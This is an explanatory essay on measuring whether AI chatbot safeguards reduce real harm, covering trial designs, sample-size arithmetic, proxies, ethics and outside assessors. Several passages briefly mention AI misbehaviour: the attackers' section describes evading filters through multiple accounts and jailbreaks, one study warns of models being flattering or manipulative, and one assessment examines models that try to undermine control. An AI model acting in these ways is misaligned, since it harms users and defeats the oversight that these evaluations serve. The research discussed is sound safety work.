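In a randomised trial, researchers assign the safeguard at random and compare harm between the people who get it and those who don't. Because people don't choose their own group, the groups should differ only by chance in age, skill, motives and anything else that affects harm, including things the researchers didn't think to measure. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult used this design, randomly assigning clinical officers rather than patients.

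The comparison is fair only if one group has the safeguard, the other doesn't, and researchers follow both equally closely. Suppose a safeguard cuts a harm from 10 cases per 100,000 people to 5, but a third of the comparison group also gets the safeguard. That group would then have about 8.3 cases per 100,000, and the safeguard would seem to prevent 40% of the harm instead of 50%.

Dropouts can make a safeguard look better than it is. If people leave because a filter annoys them and the company loses track of them, the filter's results will omit any harm they later suffer. Researchers therefore have to keep following people who leave and count them in their original group.

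Researchers outside the AI companies already run randomised studies of how chatbots affect users' daily lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased the time people spent socialising. The same methods could test a safeguard, though neither study did so.

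### How many people a trial needs

A few thousand people are enough to detect changes in common outcomes such as loneliness. Serious harm is much rarer. Suppose a new chatbot protection is meant to halve a harm that strikes one user in 100,000 each year. The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the risk without the protection (0.00001) and *p*₂ is the risk with it (0.000005). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless protection would appear to have an effect in 5% of trials. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a real halving of the risk would be detected in 80% of trials.

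The answer is about 4.7 million users in each group, followed for a year. Researchers would expect 47 cases without the protection and about 24 with it. ChatGPT could supply that many people from less than 1% of its users, but few other services could. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| What the trial has to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| A harm of 1 in 100,000 falls by half | 4.7 million |
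| The same harm falls by a quarter | 22 million |
| The same harm falls by a tenth | 149 million |
| The same harm falls by half, but researchers learn of only one case in five | 23.5 million |
| A harm of 1 in 1,000 falls by half, in a trial limited to people at high risk | 47,000 |

Limiting the trial to people at high risk makes it far more practical. Researchers would have to identify these people before assigning them to groups, and the result would apply only to people like them. If the provider's software picked the participants, for example, the trial would not measure the effect on people in danger whom the software had missed.

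Trials that assign whole clinics, schools or clinicians need more people, because those who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The required number rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average number of people per clinician, and the ICC (intracluster correlation) measures how alike the outcomes of people with the same clinician are. An ICC of 0 means they are no more alike than the outcomes of people with different clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinical officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of only about 0.006. Even an ICC this small increased the number of patients they needed by half.

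### Rolling out in random order

In a staggered rollout, every clinic, school or country eventually gets the safeguard, but in a random order. Researchers compare places that already have it with places that don't have it yet. This design suits a provider that has to expand slowly anyway. For example, if OpenAI only had enough trained reviewers to introduce a new kind of alert in a few countries each month, it could randomize the order.

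The analysis has to account for changes over time, because more places have the safeguard late in the study than early on. Suppose a harm is falling in every school for unrelated reasons, from 10 cases per 1,000 pupils in the first term to 8, 6 and 4 in the next three. One group of schools gets a useless safeguard in the second term, another in the third and another in the fourth, while the last group gets it after the study ends. If the groups are the same size, the average is 5.3 cases in terms with the safeguard and 8 in terms without it, so the useless safeguard appears to prevent a third of the harm. Comparing schools within the same term correctly shows no difference.

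The result can still be misleading if the waiting schools change their behaviour because they know the safeguard is coming. It will also underestimate the effect if the safeguard takes time to work, as AI Consult did, because many places will have only just started using it.

### Inviting people at random

Some safeguards are optional, so researchers can't assign people to use them. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), an announcement in Japanese, describes one that lets adult ChatGPT users name a friend or relative as a "trusted contact". OpenAI may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. People who have someone to name are probably safer than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would make the feature look more effective than it is.

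OpenAI could instead invite a random half of its users to name a contact, then compare everyone it invited with everyone it didn't, whether or not they accepted. This is a randomised encouragement design. To estimate the effect on people who joined because of the invitation, researchers divide:

effect on those who joined = difference in harm ÷ difference in take-up

Suppose 25% of invited users name a contact, compared with 5% of the others, and that 9 in 100,000 invited users are harmed, compared with 10 in 100,000 of the others. Dividing the difference in harm (1 in 100,000) by the difference in uptake (0.20) gives 5 cases prevented for every 100,000 people who named a contact because they were invited.

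The calculation is valid only if the invitation affects harm solely through the feature. An invitation might also remind lonely people to call a friend, or alert them that OpenAI's staff may read what they write, which could stop them from confiding in the chatbot. The design also needs 149 million users per group to detect the effect, because harm in the whole invited group falls by only a tenth. The design is therefore better suited to common outcomes, such as whether people in distress talked to someone they trust.

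### Comparing changes between groups

When a safeguard wasn't assigned at random, researchers can still compare how much harm changed in a group that got it with how much harm changed in a group that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels of harm, but it assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the safeguard.

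ChatGPT for Teens is a good candidate for study because it applies only to users who appear to be under 18. Researchers with suitable records from before and after its launch could compare the change among users aged 16 and 17 with the change among those aged 18 and 19. If the share who received advice on hiding an eating disorder fell from 8% to 5% in the younger group and from 7% to 6% in the older group, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 2 percentage points (the younger group's 3-point fall minus the older group's 1-point fall).

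This would solve a problem with Common Sense Media's test, which couldn't separate the teen protections from other changes to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had also updated the model that summer, the update would probably have affected both age groups and largely cancelled out of the comparison. However, the launch came in late August, and the start of the school year may affect a 17-year-old more than a 19-year-old. Teenagers who registered as adults would also be counted in the adult group, which would make the protections look less effective.

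Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee the trends would have stayed similar without the safeguard. The comparison is least trustworthy when an institution adopts a safeguard because of an unusually bad month, since the next month would probably have been better anyway.

### Following one trend

If everyone got the safeguard at once, the only remaining comparison is with the past. An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the change to predict what would have happened next, then compares the prediction with what did happen. A simple version is:

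harm at time *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × after + *d* × time since the change

The coefficient *b* is the trend before the safeguard. "After" is 0 before the safeguard starts and 1 from then on, so *c* is the immediate jump or drop. The coefficient *d* shows whether the trend became steeper or flatter.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses similar reasoning to study the arrival of language models. In four large collections of papers, it tracks the share of citations that match no known publication. Some citations failed to match before language models existed, because of typing mistakes and gaps in databases, so the study attributes only the increase over that earlier rate to invented citations.

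Comparing outcomes after a safeguard with the earlier trend works only if that trend would otherwise have continued and nothing else changed at the same time. Grok's image restrictions would be hard to assess this way from image counts alone, because X imposed them near the peak of a craze. A straight line fitted to the first week of January would keep rising, so almost any later count would make the restrictions look effective.

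### Testing a court's certification rule

A stronger natural experiment is possible in the courts, because many federal courts assign cases to judges at random and only some judges require certification. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a law firm's tracker, labels 224 entries as requiring disclosure or verification. Researchers could find courts with both kinds of judge and compare the briefs filed before each.

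Researchers should check a random sample of legal briefs for invented citations. Such a sample would include errors that nobody had noticed, unlike the more than 1,000 flawed filings that Liu and colleagues identified, so the result wouldn't depend on how alert the judge or opposing lawyers were. Sampling only one brief from each case would prevent a warning about one brief from affecting another in the sample.

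Software could look up the citations, but people should confirm every one it flags. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a 17% rate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research. When the citations were extracted properly from the source files of 50 surveys, the rate was about 0.14%.

False alarms would also make the rule's effect look smaller. Suppose 3% of briefs contain an invented citation without the rule and 1.5% do with it. Software that catches 84% of the flawed briefs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would flag 7.4% of all briefs without the rule and 6.2% with it. The share of briefs flagged would fall by only 16%, even though the share with invented citations fell by half.

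With careful checking, the sample-size formula gives about 1,530 briefs on each side, assuming that briefs before the same judge are no more alike than any others. If the intraclass correlation among briefs before the same judge is 0.01, a study with 30 judges on each side needs about 3,100 briefs per side. With only ten judges on each side and the same correlation, no number of briefs would be enough, because extra briefs can't average out the differences between so few judges.

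A bigger problem is that judges aren't randomly chosen to adopt the rule, even though cases are randomly assigned to judges. Judges who adopt it may already be known for heavy fines, and lawyers may check their citations because of the fines rather than the rule. Researchers could measure how filings before each of these judges changed after the rule began, then subtract the change among judges without a rule. They could also check the complaints, the documents that open each case. Lawyers usually file these before they know who the judge will be, so the share with invented citations should be similar for judges with and without the rule.

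A court could run a better experiment by having its electronic filing system require the certification in randomly selected cases. Each judge would then have cases with and without the requirement, so differences in strictness between judges wouldn't distort the comparison. Some lawyers who got used to checking in cases with the requirement would also check in cases without it, which would make the rule look less effective than it is.

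The study would still measure invented citations rather than harm. To get closer to measuring harm, researchers could ask opposing lawyers how much time they spent on each fake case and check whether any court relied on it.

### What ordinary A/B tests miss

Companies often test changes by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a product. These A/B tests are randomised trials, but they usually measure only what happens inside the product. If a filter stops someone from getting self-harm instructions and they get them from another chatbot, the company records a success. To detect this, researchers would have to follow people outside the product, for example by recruiting volunteers who agree to share their use of several services and answer questions afterwards.

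The person harmed may not be a user. Suppose a company wants to know whether a filter on its image generator protects teenagers from fake nude images. Giving the filter to only some pupils in a school wouldn't work, because a pupil without it could make an image of a classmate who has it. Researchers would need to assign whole schools to have the filter or not, then survey all the pupils, including those who never use the generator.

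Attackers can also respond to the test. If half of all accounts have a filter, someone who opens three accounts has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one without it. The test might show far fewer harmful answers on filtered accounts even if the filter does little to stop that attacker. After the full launch, there would be no unfiltered accounts, but attackers would have more reason to develop and share a jailbreak. The effect during the test could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect a year later.

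Changes to the model cause a different problem. If both groups get each update at the same time, the comparison remains fair, but the result averages the effect across several products. A filter that prevents 60% of harm with the old model and 20% with the new one might appear to prevent 40%, which is wrong for both models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one period rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do. A provider could randomise again with each major model, report the results separately, and combine them only if they were similar.

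### When a proxy can replace harm

Few trials can include millions of people, so most will have to use a proxy, which can mislead even when the randomisation is sound. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports an A/B test of a redesigned customer-service assistant on about 2,700 users. The share of responses transferring a user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the rate at which people actually took over hardly changed, going from 8.56% to 8.20%. Using the first measure to judge access to human help would have greatly overstated the drop.

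A proxy isn't trustworthy just because it correlates with harm. Suppose users who receive a hotline number are less likely to hurt themselves. The chatbot may offer the number mostly to people who say openly that they are in distress, and those people may be more willing to seek help anyway. Offering the number to everyone else might not reduce self-harm.

A validation study has to show that when a safeguard changes the proxy, such as the number of harmful answers, harm changes too. Ideally, researchers would run several randomised trials that measured both, and plot the reduction in one against the reduction in the other. If harm consistently fell by about half as much as harmful answers did, a later trial that found 40% fewer harmful answers would suggest about 20% less harm. The later trial might then need only thousands of users.

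That prediction applies only to similar safeguards and users. A filter that removes harmful answers by ending the conversation may affect people differently from one that offers them support. The link may also weaken once companies train their models to do well on the proxy (Goodhart's law).

In the Kenyan trial, notes improved without a clear fall in treatment failures. One trial can't establish a general relationship, but this result is a good reason not to use ratings of notes as a substitute for measuring patients' health. Similarly, Luettgau and colleagues' trial is a reason not to judge personal advice by how many people follow it.

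Studies of mental-health chatbots need to check what happens to users after the conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health support chatbot and found that it had offered crisis resources in every case of suicide risk that the audit flagged and clinicians confirmed. A follow-up study could ask consenting users whether they had contacted anyone, and link their answers with hospital records. It would also have to include conversations that the audit had not flagged, or it would miss people whose danger neither the chatbot nor the audit detected.

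Simulations are useful before that stage. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes finding the first worrying reply in a simulated conversation, replacing it with a calmer one and running the conversation again. This lets researchers compare the same simulated user with and without the change, which is impossible with a real person. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with people in crisis, and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make the simulations more realistic.

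### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

The obvious objection to a trial is that it leaves some people without protection. If a company believes a safeguard prevents suicides, withholding it from half of its teenage users to measure its effect seems cruel.

The objection is strong when good evidence shows that the safeguard works. Most of the safeguards discussed so far lack such evidence, and some can do harm. An alert can reach an abusive parent, and a blocked conversation can leave someone with only an error message. Launching an untested safeguard to everyone is also an experiment on users, but without the comparison group needed to tell whether it hurt them.

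Researchers can often study a safeguard without denying anyone protection. They could compare two versions, such as an alert to a parent and an alert to an adult the teenager chose. This would show which version is better, but equal results wouldn't show whether either one works. When a provider can't reach everyone at once, it can add groups in random order. This delays nobody longer than necessary, but the study can measure only effects that appear before the last group joins.

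Researchers could also keep the existing safeguards and add another for one group. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns people during a chat when the model seems overconfident, flattering or manipulative. Its field study followed 45 chatbot users to see whether their awareness of risks and their use of chatbots changed. A larger trial could give the tool to a random half of its volunteers. It would measure only the extra benefit of the warnings, which might be small if the existing safeguards already prevent most of the harm.

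The Kenyan trial shows how to limit the remaining risk. An independent board reviewed its safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping it. Investigators had to report any death or other serious event to the board within 48 hours. Patients gave written consent, and minors aged 12 or over agreed alongside a guardian. Requiring a guardian's consent would be a problem for a trial of parental alerts, because the teenagers with most to fear from an alert might be the least likely to get permission to take part.

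Filters against weapons questions are harder to test in randomized trials because the potential victims aren't participants, can't consent and could be very numerous. Comparing two versions of a filter is acceptable only if researchers believe both are strong, which rules out switching the filter off for a random group of the public. Researchers will have to rely on red teams and on supervised studies in which participants do harmless tasks that require skills similar to those used in weapons work.

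### Who could run the studies

A provider already has much of what a large trial needs, including users, the ability to randomize them, and records of which model and safeguards each person had. It usually doesn't know what happened to them afterwards. Outside researchers could get that information from hospitals, helplines or the users themselves, and a trusted third party could match the two sets of records so that neither the provider nor the researchers saw both.

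The researchers should also register their plan before the trial starts, including the main outcome, the number of participants and the method of analysis. Otherwise, a provider could measure dozens of outcomes and publish only those that appear significant. If a useless safeguard is tested on 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. The Kenyan researchers registered their trial and published their protocol and analysis plan. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for building AI Consult but had no role in designing the trial, analysing the data or deciding to publish.

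OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting outside assessors in late 2026, but for purposes other than measuring whether safeguards reduce harm. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither Apollo's plan nor Transluce's mentions following users or running experiments on the live product.

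The terms would also make an independent trial difficult. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticised the assessors' narrow access and said none of them could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

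Anthropic's arrangement is broader. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Those redactions need not prevent METR from publishing the totals for each group in a trial. But METR's task is to assess Anthropic's safety practices and the risks of its models, and a study of users would need different expertise, ethical approval and a way to learn what happened to people outside the product.

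Embedded assessors could more realistically audit a trial that the company ran with medical or social researchers. They could confirm that assignment was random, that the safeguard was on for the right people, and that the company reported every outcome it had registered. An assessor on a six-week visit could check the set-up, but someone would have to return when the results came in.

No language-model provider appears to have published a randomised test that compares its own users with and without a safeguard and measures harm to people. The closest is the 2025 study at Penda, which OpenAI funded, but it mainly measured errors in notes, and it tested a model that checked clinicians' work rather than a safeguard on the model.
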